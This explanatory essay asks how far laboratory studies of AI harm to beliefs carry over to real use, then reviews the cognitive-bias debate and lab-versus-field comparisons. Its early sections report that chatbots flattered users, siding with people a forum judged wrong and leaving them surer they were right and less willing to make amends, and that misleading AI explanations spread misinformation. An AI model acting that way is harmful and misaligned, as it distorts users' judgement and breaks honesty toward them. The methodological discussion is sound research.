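# How far laboratory evidence that AI harms people's beliefs and judgement applies to real use

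## What do the laboratory studies measure, and what would it mean for them to generalize?

Epistemic harm is damage to how well a person forms beliefs. An AI chatbot such as ChatGPT might cause it by misleading or flattering its users, or by doing so much of their thinking that they lose the habit. Psychologists and computer scientists test for this harm mainly with experiments. They typically pay people recruited online, randomly assign each one to a version of a chatbot, and ask about their beliefs a few minutes later.

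Several of these experiments have found sizeable effects. But people who use chatbots at home are unpaid and have their own reasons for using them, often over months. The effects on them could be smaller, larger or absent. Whether the findings apply to them is a question of external validity, the degree to which a study's result holds for other people, AI systems, outcomes, settings and times.

### Four forms of epistemic harm

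The simplest form of harm is false belief. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Danry and colleagues in which misleading AI explanations persuaded people more than accurate ones did, raising belief in misinformation and lowering belief in accurate information. Another form is unwarranted confidence, which is more certainty than the evidence supports. For example, someone who describes a quarrel to a chatbot and hears only their own side repeated back may become surer they were right without learning anything new about the quarrel.

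Over-reliance means accepting an AI's answer when one's own judgement or a quick check would have served better. In another experiment that Wu and colleagues describe, Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong AI answers when the AI opened with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". Lost skill is a decline in the ability to judge for oneself. After a year of having a chatbot check every draft, an editor working without it might miss errors they would once have caught. Skills take time to fade, so a single short session cannot show this form, though it can show the other three.

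A change in belief is not in itself a harm. Wu and colleagues asked 304 participants to rate, on a slider from 0% to 100%, how likely they thought a claim was or how far they agreed with an opinion, before and after reading an AI reply. The researchers measured whether each person crossed the midpoint (a "belief switch") and how far they moved towards the AI's position (a "belief shift"). Very confident AI messages shifted beliefs but produced fewer switches than moderately confident ones, so counting only switches would have missed part of their influence.

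Neither measure, however, distinguishes harm from help. A move from 60% to 90% is an improvement if the claim is true and a harm if it is false, and opinions may have no correct answer to check against. With the same methods, researchers have also found benefits from AI. Wu and colleagues cite work by Costello and colleagues in which conversations with a chatbot helped people reject conspiracy theories. Anyone who doubts the findings of harm because the setting was artificial has to doubt the findings of benefit too.

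### A typical experiment, step by step

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user. They first measured how common it is in 11 AI models, which affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

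Three experiments with 2,405 participants then tested how such replies affect people. In the most lifelike one, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their past. An earlier preprint with the same title, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), describes the procedure in more detail.

The researchers recruited participants on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Of the 1,713 people who signed up, 881 left at the first step because they could not recall a conflict "very similar" to any of four examples: a dispute over boundaries in a relationship, meddling in someone else's business, excluding someone, or making someone uncomfortable. Another 32 failed an attention check. Those who finished received $4 for about 20 minutes. The researchers chose ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts, partly to avoid distressing participants and partly so that their opinions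 could change.

The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one of two chatbots, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The sycophantic version had hidden instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", while the other had hidden instructions to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. Participants described the conflict and could take the conversation wherever they liked for eight rounds.

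Afterwards, participants rated how right or wrong their behaviour had been on a scale from 1 to 7. They also rated three statements about making amends (that they should apologize, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves), and the researchers averaged these three ratings. Other questions covered the quality of the replies, trust in the AI and willingness to use it again. At the end, the researchers told participants that the AI's stance had been assigned in advance and was not a real judgement of them.

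The other two experiments used vignettes, short written dilemmas in which participants imagined themselves. All four dilemmas came from Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The table gives the differences between the sycophantic and non-sycophantic groups that Cheng and colleagues report in the published article, in scale points with 95% confidence intervals.

| Experiment | Participants | What they did | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to make amends |
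|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 804 | Read one AI reply to a vignette, in a warm or a neutral tone | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
| 2b | 801 | Read one reply to a vignette, labelled as written by a human or by an AI | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
| 3 | 800 | Discussed their own conflict in a live chat | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

In the live chat, these differences amount to a rise of about 25% in feeling right and a fall of about 10% in willingness to make amends. The percentages imply that willingness averaged nearly 5 out of 7 after the critical chat and about 4.4 after the flattering one, so even the flattered group leaned slightly towards making amends. Participants nonetheless rated the flattering version's replies 0.46 points higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

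### Did the AI cause the difference?

Internal validity concerns whether the AI, rather than something else, produced the gap between the groups in the study. The experiment is strong in this respect. Participants were assigned to chatbots at random, so the two groups should have differed beforehand only by chance, including in temperament and in how badly they had behaved. The confidence intervals are far enough from zero to make chance an unlikely explanation for the gap. The gap is therefore a treatment effect, the average difference in an outcome that comes from assigning people to one condition rather than another.

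The study compared a flattering AI with one instructed to disapprove, so it doesn't measure the effect of sycophancy alone. Suppose participants would have rated themselves 4.7 out of 7 if they had talked to no one. The flattering AI might then have raised its group's ratings by half a point while the critical AI lowered the other group's by half a point. But criticism could also account for the entire difference between the groups, and the published results fit either explanation. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline, and explain that participants often read "neutral" replies as quiet approval.

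The two chatbots gave different verdicts, and the sycophantic one also mentioned the other person in the conflict less often and rarely asked the user to consider that person's point of view. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this narrower focus may explain part of the effect. If so, an AI that agreed with its user but still brought up the other side might do less damage, but the experiment did not include one.

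A change in people's judgement is also not necessarily a harm. For the vignettes, the forum's verdict provides a rough standard, because participants who felt more in the right had moved away from what most readers thought. The live chat has no such standard, because nobody else judged the conflicts. If the critical AI talked a participant who had behaved reasonably into feeling guilty, that counts toward the measured difference in the same way as the flattering AI talking a participant out of guilt. The live experiment is good evidence that AI can change people's confidence in their own conduct. That the extra confidence was unwarranted is an inference, but a plausible one given how readily the models sided with people whom the forum had faulted.

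### Five ways in which life can differ from the study

People who use AI in daily life may differ from those in the studies. Cheng and colleagues studied English speakers living in the United States and, for the live chat, only the half or so who could recall a suitable conflict. Some traits changed the size of the effect. In experiment 2a, sycophancy had a larger effect on how right participants thought they were if they viewed AI more favourably, so the effect might be larger among AI enthusiasts than it was in the study.

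The treatment may also differ between the laboratory and real use. In this study, the researchers checked that their sycophantic chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial systems do, but the critical chatbot they compared it with has no counterpart in ordinary life. A person at home who does not get flattery from an AI will more likely get a balanced answer, ask a friend, or brood alone. Applying the measured effect to that person assumes that those alternatives would have had the same influence as an AI instructed to condemn.

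The study recorded ratings given minutes after the conversation, but the outcome that matters is whether people apologize to those they have wronged. Participants in the vignette experiments also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read the non-sycophantic reply, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the sycophantic one. Writing such a message is closer to apologizing in real life than giving a rating is, but the recipient was imaginary. Demand characteristics, which are cues in a study from which participants can guess what the researchers expect, may also have affected the ratings.

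Setting covers the circumstances that were the same for everyone in the study. All the participants in the live chat typed into a survey page, for pay, about a conflict that the researchers had asked them to remember. The Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab* reports a distinction from Gregory Mitchell, who compared laboratory and field findings. Some psychologists aim for "mundane realism" and copy the outward features of everyday situations, while others aim for "psychological realism" and try to prompt the same thoughts and feelings by different means. The live chat has a good deal of both, since the window resembles a real chatbot and the memories are real. But it leaves out a person's decision to open the chatbot when upset about something that happened that day.

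Finally, the political scientist Kevin Munger (2019) argues in *Knowledge Decays* that findings about fast-changing things lose their value as those things change, and that the internet has made this a large source of error in social science. Munger's term is temporal validity, a form of external validity in which the target setting lies in the future, "which, of course, is always the case" (*Temporal Validity*). *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* gives the example of experiments on Facebook and Instagram that researchers ran in 2020 and published in 2023. Instagram moved to a heavily algorithmic feed in 2021, and by the time the results were published, the platforms no longer existed in the form studied.

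Chatbots change at least as fast. When Cheng and colleagues measured the sycophancy of 11 models in 2025, the set already included GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o. *Gnostic notes on temporal validity*, a published reply to Munger, says his argument may be too pessimistic about research as people practise it. That view has some merit for sycophancy. How flattering a chatbot is can change with the next release, but people's liking for agreement presumably changes much more slowly. Findings about how people respond to flattery should therefore stay valid for longer than measurements of how much they get.

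How much of a laboratory result has to carry over depends on how the result will be used. A regulator weighing the costs of a rule needs the size of the effect in the population concerned. A psychologist testing whether affirmation makes people less willing to apologize may need only the direction of the effect. Direction is easier to defend, because an effect can shrink by half in a new setting and still be in the same direction. Mitchell advised taking external validity "finding by finding, setting by setting". In his comparison, laboratory studies of gender differences held up particularly badly under more realistic conditions, so a good average record for laboratory research is weak evidence that any single result will generalize.

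### Reweighting, and where it stops working

When the mix of people is the only difference, arithmetic can correct for it. The method is to divide the participants into groups, estimate the treatment effect in each group, and average those effects using each group's share of the population of interest in place of its share of the sample:

target effect = Σ (effect in group g × share of group g in the target population)

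The sum runs over all the groups. Suppose a flattering chatbot raises people's certainty by 2 points among light users of AI and by 8 points among heavy users. In a sample with 80% light users and 20% heavy users, the average effect is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2 points. In a population with 30% light users and 70% heavy users, it is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.2 points. The average nearly doubles because the population has a larger share of heavy users, even though the effect within each group is the same.

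The correction makes the average less precise. If the sample has 800 people, only 160 of them are heavy users, and their answers make up 70% of the new average. Assuming that answers are equally spread out in both groups, the margin of error grows by about 60%. The method also needs some members of every group that matters, because reweighting cannot account for people the study never recruited.

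A harder requirement is that light users in the study respond like light users elsewhere, and likewise for heavy users. If people who sign up for paid studies are unusually easy to sway, and no survey question measures this, then the figures of 2 and 8 are themselves too high for everyone else.

The formula also doesn't predict what will happen as light users become heavy ones. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, a guide from a research network on governance and politics, warns that an effect may vary with a trait that doesn't cause the variation. Perhaps lonely people use chatbots more and are also more affected by praise from them. If so, a sociable person who became a heavy user would still respond like a light user, by 2 points rather than 8.

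Reweighting fails when the setting changes the effect within each group. If people at home can close the window or ask a friend, the effect might fall to 1 point for light users and 3 for heavy users. The true average in the 30/70 population would then be 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3 = 2.4 points, less than half the reweighted estimate of 6.2. The reweighted estimate could just as easily be too low. If people turn to chatbots mostly when they are upset and badly want someone to agree with them, the effects at home might be 4 and 10 points, for an average of 8.2. The experimental data cannot show which average is closer to the truth, because every participant was in the study's setting. Reweighting can adjust for the mix of users only because the study included both kinds.

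The results in the table suggest that this worry is more than theoretical. All three experiments drew on US adults with a similar balance of age and sex, yet the effect on how right participants felt was 2.07 and 1.55 points with the vignettes and 1.03 in the live chat. Reweighting by age or sex would not bring 2.07 down to 1.03. In the live chat, participants discussed their own conflict instead of an imagined one, held a conversation instead of reading a single reply, and dealt with an ambiguous case instead of one in which the forum had found fault. Because these changes were made together, it is impossible to say which mattered most. Still, the effect was a third to a half smaller in the live chat, which is closer to ordinary life than the vignettes but some distance from it.

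### What an artificial experiment can show

In a 1983 article in *American Psychologist*, the psychologist Douglas Mook rejected the assumption made so far, that researchers run experiments to predict ordinary life. He argued that critics who dismiss a study as artificial often fault it for failing to do something it was not meant to do. Many experiments test a theory's prediction about how people will behave under particular laboratory conditions. An artificial finding can also matter because it shows that something can happen, even if it rarely does, and a study of this kind need not estimate how often.

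Chow (1987), in *Science, Ecological Validity and Experimentation*, argued that Mook had conceded too much, and that artificial conditions may be exactly what a test requires. Chow gives the example of a wet road, which rain or someone washing it would explain. Checking another street does little to decide between the two explanations, because someone may have washed that street as well. Checking the leaves at the top of a tall tree does much more, because they are unlikely to have been washed, even though they resemble the road far less than another street does.

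In Experiment 2b, participants read identical AI-written replies, but Cheng and colleagues told some of them that a person had written the text. This deception has no close parallel in everyday chatbot use, but it helps separate two explanations that are hard to distinguish there. One is that sycophancy works because people defer to machines as impartial, in which case the label should have changed its effect. The other is that affirmation works whoever gives it, in which case the label should have made little difference. The label had no significant effect on how right participants felt or on their willingness to make amends, even though they trusted the supposed human more.

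Mook's defence covers only claims about what can happen. One such claim is that a single conversation with a flattering AI can leave people surer of themselves than a conversation with a critical one, and the live-chat experiment supports it well. Cheng and colleagues go further. They write that almost anyone can be susceptible, that effects in the real world could be far more severe, and that regulators could require audits for sycophancy before a model's release. Claims about how many people are harmed and how badly are forecasts, which can be wrong if real use differs from the experiment in people, treatment, outcome, setting or time.

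Mook also argued that artificiality can sometimes strengthen a generalization, for example when an effect appears under conditions that should suppress it. That argument is hard to apply here, because the researchers chose ambiguous conflicts so that opinions could change.

The philosopher Julian Reiss raises a more radical objection, arguing that the division into internal and external validity encourages bad reasoning. It implies that to find out whether something causes harm in the world, researchers must first establish the effect in an experiment and then ask whether it holds elsewhere. Reiss denies that the first step is necessary, because evidence can bear directly on the situation of interest. Records of real conversations, or a study of people using chatbots in their own lives, could reveal a harm that no laboratory had produced. By the same reasoning, failing to find an effect in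 a 20-minute session would not show that chatbots have none over a year.

Even so, experiments supply much of the evidence on epistemic harm, and many people use them to judge how common it is. For that purpose, the choice of situations matters as much as the choice of people. Cheng and colleagues screened for four kinds of conflict, and for their vignettes they picked posts on which GPT-4o and the forum disagreed. An estimate of frequency would need a representative design, which samples tasks from the situations people actually face, as a poll samples respondents from a population.

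## What did the dispute over cognitive biases show about laboratory tasks?

Psychologists were arguing about the choice of laboratory tasks long before chatbots existed. From the early 1970s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman ran experiments in which people made large, consistent errors about probability. They attributed these errors, called biases, to mental shortcuts called heuristics. Critics led by Gerd Gigerenzer replied that many of the errors came from the tasks. Researchers on both sides then varied the wording, numbers and questions to see when the errors appeared and disappeared, and eventually two opponents designed experiments together.

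### Linda and the mammogram

The best-known task concerns a fictional woman called Linda. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman described her as 31, single, outspoken and very bright, a former philosophy student who had cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants ranked eight statements about her from most to least probable. One was "Linda is a bank teller", and a longer one added that she was also an active feminist.

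The longer statement cannot be the more probable of the two. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so if 5 in 100 women like Linda work as bank tellers, at most 5 can be feminist bank tellers. This is the conjunction rule:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

Yet 89% of undergraduates with no statistical training ranked Linda as more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, as did 85% of doctoral students who had taken several advanced courses in probability, statistics and decision theory. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy. They explained it by the representativeness heuristic, in which people judge how probable something is by how well it fits a stereotype. A separate group had ranked the same statements by how closely Linda resembled a typical member of each class. Their average rankings were almost identical to the average rankings by probability, with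 a correlation of 0.98.

Tversky and Kahneman had expected people to notice the problem when both statements were in front of them, and they tried several ways to make it more obvious. They gave 142 students only the two statements, and 85% still chose the longer one. When they changed the shorter statement to say that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the feminist movement, 57% made the error. When they asked people which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56% picked the longer one. Training in statistics did help once the comparison was plain. On one such version, 82% of undergraduates made the error, compared with 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses.

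Experts also made the error when judging matters in their own field. In one study, 103 physicians ranked how likely a patient, such as a woman with a blood clot in her lungs, was to have various symptoms. On average, 91% ranked the combination of a common symptom and a rare one as more probable than the rare one alone.

Other experiments concerned base rates, meaning how common something is before anyone looks at the evidence in a particular case. In a standard example, 1% of forty-year-old women who attend routine screening have breast cancer. A woman with cancer has an 80% chance of a positive mammogram, and a woman without it has a 9.6% chance. If a woman tests positive, the probability that she has cancer follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence:

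P(cancer given positive) = (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.008 / 0.103 ≈ 7.8%

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, cite Eddy's 1982 report that 95 out of 100 physicians put the answer between 70% and 80%. Those physicians gave far too little weight to how rare the cancer is.

Many readers drew sweeping conclusions from such results. The psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel wrote in 1980 that the robustness and generality of the base-rate fallacy were "matters of established fact", and the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould concluded that human minds "are not built" to work by the rules of probability. The philosopher Stephen Stich worried that the conjunction fallacy might distort people's estimates of the risk of nuclear accidents. According to Costello and Watts (2016), the fallacy helped turn psychologists away from an older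 view of people as "intuitive statisticians".

Tversky and Kahneman made more careful claims than some of their readers about how often people make such errors. They wrote that they had constructed their problems to elicit conjunction errors, and that the results were therefore not an unbiased estimate of how common the errors are. To separate resemblance from probability, they needed a description that fitted a feminist but not a bank teller. The figure of 85% applies only to that description and others like it. Cheng and colleagues' choice of vignettes has the same limitation. But Tversky and Kahneman suspected that the underlying tendency to overestimate the probability of whatever fits a stereotype was more common than the fallacy.

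### What participants took "probable" to mean

Some critics suspected that participants were answering a different question from the one the researchers meant to ask. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that listeners expect what a speaker tells them to be relevant. But anyone who applies the conjunction rule can solve the Linda problem without reading her description. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, argued that participants assume the description must matter, and so take "probable" in an everyday sense such as "plausible". If "probable" means "plausible", the longer statement is a sensible choice, since the description gives some reason to think Linda is a feminist and none to think she is a bank teller.

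To find out how people read the word "probability", Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, 15 of whom broke the conjunction rule. The students then had to explain the task to an imaginary participant whose German was too weak to understand the word. Only 7 of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical, such as "frequency" or "percentage". The most common paraphrase was "possibility". Of the 15 students who broke the rule, 12 offered no mathematical paraphrase.

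In a second experiment, Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked some participants to rate how typical Linda was of each category before they judged the probabilities. These participants had already used the description once, so they had less reason to think that the probability question was also about resemblance. Their error rate was 59%, compared with 88% among those who judged only the probabilities. Among participants who thought aloud, the error rate was 27% with the typicality rating and 82% without it. The researchers had no explanation for why thinking aloud made the difference so much larger.

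The second experiment is better evidence than the one in Munich, where students gave their paraphrases after ranking the statements. Some of those students may have been describing how they reached their answer instead of how they first understood the word. But even in the second experiment, most people who did not think aloud made the error after rating typicality.

Errors in betting are harder to explain by a misreading of "probable", since a bet pays out according to what happens. Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine rolling a die with four green faces and two red ones 20 times, and to pick a sequence that would win them $25 if it appeared. The options included red-green-red-red-red and the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The longer sequence contains the shorter one, so it cannot be more likely to appear, but 65% of students playing for real money chose it. Hertwig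 and Gigerenzer pointed to a suggestion that the students were betting on the number of reds and greens and ignoring their order, in which case the longer sequence would have been the better bet. That is possible, but it is a different misreading and needs its own test.

Tversky and Kahneman had tested for one such misreading themselves. The physicians' rankings would have made sense if they took a rare symptom listed alone to mean that the patient had no other symptoms. But of the 62 physicians who answered a question about this, 60 said they had not read it that way. Wording seems to account for much of the error rate in the Linda problem, but not all of it.

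### Percentages and counts

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage objected to stating the problems in percentages. They argued that for most of their history people, like foraging animals, learned about risks by keeping a rough count of cases, and that percentages came into common use only in the 19th century. On this view, people who fail a problem stated in percentages may still be able to reason about base rates, just as a pocket calculator that can't process Roman numerals can still multiply.

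Their alternative is natural frequencies, which are counts of cases that keep the base rate built in. The mammogram problem then begins with 1,000 women who attend screening:

- 10 of the 1,000 have breast cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive.
- 990 do not have it, and 95 of those 990 test positive.

Of the 8 + 95 = 103 women who test positive, 8 have cancer, which is again about 7.8%. The solver no longer has to multiply by the base rate, because the count of 8 true positives already reflects that only 10 women have the disease. Writing "1% of women" instead of "a 1% chance" would still require the multiplication, so Gigerenzer and Hoffrage predicted that it would not help.

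They tested the idea on 60 students in Salzburg with 15 problems of this type. They asked the students to write down their reasoning, and counted an answer as Bayesian only if both the number and the method were right. The students' answers were Bayesian 16% of the time when the problems used probabilities and 46% of the time when they used natural frequencies. In a follow-up with physicians and four diagnostic problems, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) found that the physicians gave the Bayesian answer 46% of the time when the problems used frequencies.

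Later researchers confirmed that the format helps, though often by less. McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective*, set out to reconcile twenty years of studies. Their full meta-analysis, published the following year, found an average success rate of 24% with natural frequencies and 4% with probabilities. The relative improvement is large, but about three quarters of people still get the problem wrong with natural frequencies. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, studied 342 college students and found that the benefit went mainly to those who were good with numbers.

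Whether the original error matters in practice depends on whether people see percentages or counts. The laboratory task is fairly realistic for a doctor who reads percentages in a textbook, but less so for one who has kept track of her own patients and so has something like the counts. The research on formats narrows the range of situations in which to expect the physicians' mistake, without showing that the mistake was just an artefact of the laboratory.

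People also break the conjunction rule less often when asked for counts instead of percentages, as Tversky and Kahneman first reported. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. Of these students, 65% gave a higher figure for the second group. That share fell to 25% when students were asked how many of 100 men were in each group, and to 11% when they also estimated how many of the men were over 55. Tversky and Kahneman thought that picturing individual people made it easier to see that one group was inside the other.

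Hertwig and Gigerenzer attributed the improvement to the wording instead, because "how many", unlike "probability", has no everyday meaning such as "plausible". In their versions of the Linda problem with 200 women, none of 20 students made the error in one study and 3 of 23 did in another. To separate the two explanations, they kept the 200 women but asked for the "probability" that one of them, Linda, was a bank teller, and 67% made the error. When they removed the number 200 but still asked "how many", only 16% did. This favours their explanation, although they also attributed part of the improvement to participants estimating numbers instead of ranking statements.

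### Picked questions and sampled questions

The psychologist Egon Brunswik, who died in 1955, made a more general criticism. He argued that researchers take care to sample people but not the situations in which they observe them. His remedy, representative design, does not always require random sampling. Researchers can also create stimuli that preserve the properties of the environment, according to *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004). In systematic design, the usual laboratory method, the experimenter instead varies one or two things and holds the rest constant.

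Brunswik's own example was a study of how well people judge the size of objects at different distances. As Hoffrage and Hertwig recount, he studied a single graduate student rather than bringing many people into a laboratory to look at a few objects. Someone interrupted her at odd moments of her day, on the street, on campus and indoors, and asked about whatever length or height she was noticing. Brunswik conceded that the situations might "not be perfectly representative of 'life'", but they were far more varied than a laboratory set. Because he had only one participant, the study shows little about how people differ.

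Research on overconfidence shows how much the choice of questions can matter. In a typical study, participants answer two-option general-knowledge questions and say how sure they are of each answer. They count as overconfident if their average confidence is higher than the percentage they get right. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, proposed that people answer such questions using cues, and that their confidence reflects how well each cue works in the world they know.

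Suppose someone has to say which of two cities is larger and knows only that one has a team in the top football league. If the city with the team is larger in 80% of such pairs, 80% confidence is right. But quiz writers prefer surprising answers, and the city with the team might be larger in only 60% of the pairs they choose. A person who relied on the same knowledge and was still 80% confident would then be overconfident by 20 percentage points.

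Gigerenzer and colleagues tested this by comparing randomly drawn questions about German cities with a conventional set of general-knowledge questions. Participants were clearly overconfident on the conventional set but not on the random one. In 2000, Peter Juslin, Anders Winman and Henrik Olsson reviewed many such studies and found the same pattern, with average overconfidence close to zero when researchers had sampled their questions. They also found that the sampled questions being easier did not fully explain the difference.

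This is probably the critics' most useful result for research on AI, because it shows that the way researchers picked the questions was enough to create an apparent bias, without any rewording. But random sampling requires someone to decide what to sample from, and pairs of German cities don't represent anything people worry about. If people consult a chatbot mainly when they are stuck, a set of hard and misleading questions might represent chatbot use better than a random draw of facts. The same uncertainty applies to Wason's rule-discovery task, in which people try to work out a hidden rule about numbers.

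### Judging one thing or two

In *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, Gigerenzer (1991) claimed that most so-called errors in probabilistic reasoning do not violate probability theory, and that apparently stable errors disappear when researchers respect distinctions such as that between a single case and a frequency. Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996. They accepted that asking for counts can help people who judge bank tellers and feminist bank tellers together, but thought this was because seeing both categories alerts people to the rule that feminist bank tellers cannot outnumber bank tellers. They thought it was better to ask different people about each category.

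Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects*, describe an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky in which students estimated how many women like Linda belonged to various categories. Most of those who saw both "bank tellers" and "bank tellers and active feminists" followed the conjunction rule, estimating no more feminist bank tellers than bank tellers overall. When separate groups judged the two categories, the average estimate was higher for feminist bank tellers than for bank tellers, even though everyone was estimating counts.

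Kahneman and Tversky preferred separate groups because they thought this was closer to real judgement. In 1983 they noted that a physician or political analyst usually concentrates on one possibility, without a more general one to compare it with. In 1982 they had asked 115 participants at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts, about the following year. One group judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations, and gave an average of 0.14%. Another group judged the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended, and gave an average of 0.47%. The second scenario is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely, but the added detail made it easier to believe, and forecasters who saw only that scenario had no comparison to help them correct the error.

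However, comparing separate groups has its own weakness. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum asked one group to rate how large the number 9 is and another to rate 221, and the average rating for 9 was higher. Each group was presumably comparing its number with similar numbers, so the two sets of ratings were not on the same scale. Random assignment does not prevent this problem, which could also affect experiments in which each participant rates only one chatbot.

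Gigerenzer replied the same year in "On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics". He argued that the norm was narrow because Kahneman and Tversky applied the conjunction rule without regard to the problem's content, and applied it to a single event, for which some statisticians hold that probability has no meaning. He and Hoffrage had already complained that representativeness was too loosely defined to be a theory of how people think. This second complaint is the bigger problem for generalizing, because a theory that does not specify when people will rely on resemblance cannot predict where the error will occur outside the laboratory.

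### Opponents run an experiment together

Hertwig next questioned the word "and" in Kahneman and Tversky's 1996 experiment. "We invited friends and colleagues" normally means everyone who is a friend or a colleague. If some students read "bank tellers and active feminists" in that way, they were right to give a higher number for it than for bank tellers. In an unpublished study in Munich, Hertwig asked separate groups of 30 students how many of 1,000 women like Linda fit a description. The average estimates were 132 for "bank tellers", 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists", and 125 for "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement". Almost a third of those who saw the phrase with "and" asked the experimenter what it meant.

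Kahneman did not believe this explained his own results. He and Hertwig agreed to design experiments together instead of exchanging more articles, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter to collect the data. They called this an adversarial collaboration. They chose the phrase "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", which is hard to read as meaning either one or the other. Hertwig predicted that the conjunction effect would disappear with this phrase, and Kahneman predicted that it would remain. Both expected it to disappear with "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement".

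In each experiment, separate groups of students estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted one category. The experiments differed in the number of filler items, which were other categories the students also had to estimate. The table gives the average estimates.

| Experiment | Filler items | Bank tellers | Feminist bank tellers, with "and" | Feminist bank tellers, with "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
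| 1 | One | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| 2 | None | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| 3 | Five, with all categories ranked first | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

Experiment 1 supported Kahneman's prediction. The effect was as large with "and are" as with "and", and it even appeared with "bank tellers who are feminists", which neither man had expected. But no phrase produced the effect for a second character, a rebellious dropout called James. Hertwig suspected the filler items and proposed leaving them out. In experiment 2 the effect appeared only with "and", as he had originally predicted. Kahneman, who called this "a complete surprise", then proposed adding more filler items and having students rank all the categories first. In experiment 3 the effect returned with both phrases, for Linda and for James.

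Kahneman and Hertwig agreed that filler items lead people to compare categories and that comparing makes the effect more likely, but they disagreed about why. Kahneman thought that people who compare categories fall back on stereotypes, while people who consider a single phrase read it more carefully. Hertwig pointed out that adding five filler items lowered the estimate for bank tellers from 21.4 to 14.3 but hardly changed the estimate for "and are". A researcher could apparently make the effect appear or disappear by choosing different filler items.

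Hertwig conceded that the ambiguity of "and" was only one cause of the effect, and Kahneman conceded that there were conditions in which people do not rely on representativeness. The procedure helped, because it required each of them to say in advance which results would change his mind. It was not quite as new as they thought. In an *Erratum* (2001), they acknowledged that Edwin Locke had earlier worked in a similar way with two opponents, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez.

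Other researchers have since tested the points still in dispute. In 2004, Katya Tentori, Nicolao Bonini and Daniel Osherson checked how people understood "and" in problems like Linda's. Most took it to mean that both things were true, and most of those people still made the error. In 2021, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the collaboration's experiments in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. FORRT's public atlas of replications classes the outcome as mixed in its entry *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects*. The effect held for Linda but did not appear for James, and there was no support for Hertwig's explanation. The effect is real, but it depended on which of two fictional people the researchers described, so nobody should expect it to be equally strong everywhere.

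### From questionnaires to the field

Most of these experiments were questionnaires. Economists asked whether biases survive in places where people trade and decide for themselves. In 2003, John List published a study of the endowment effect, the tendency to value something more highly once one owns it. At a market for sports memorabilia, he gave people one of two similar items at random and offered to exchange it for the other. If ownership made no difference, about half should have accepted. Inexperienced traders mostly kept what they had, while experienced traders exchanged about as often as standard economic theory predicts. List also followed some traders over time and found signs that experience itself reduced the bias, though people without the bias may also be more likely to keep trading.

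Steven Levitt and List broadened the argument in 2007. They warned mainly that laboratory games in which people share money with strangers may overstate generosity, because participants know a researcher is watching, play for small sums and have chosen to take part. Colin Camerer replied that the few studies that closely matched a laboratory task with a field setting mostly found similar behaviour in both. He also said that laboratory experiments don't have to predict behaviour in any particular setting, which is close to Mook's defence of artificial experiments.

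Gregory Mitchell's 2012 comparison used much broader evidence than either side of that exchange, collecting meta-analyses that gave both a laboratory and a field estimate of the same effect. Overall, effects that were large in the laboratory tended to be large in the field. The match was close in research on work and organizations but much looser in social psychology, where some effects changed direction. Experiments on flattery and persuasion by AI have more in common with social psychology, so the overall match probably overstates how well their results apply outside the laboratory.

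A high correlation of this kind also shows little about how large the effects are in the field. If every effect were half as large in the field as in the laboratory, the correlation would still be perfect. A laboratory estimate of how much harm a chatbot does could therefore be twice the real figure and still be consistent with Mitchell's results.

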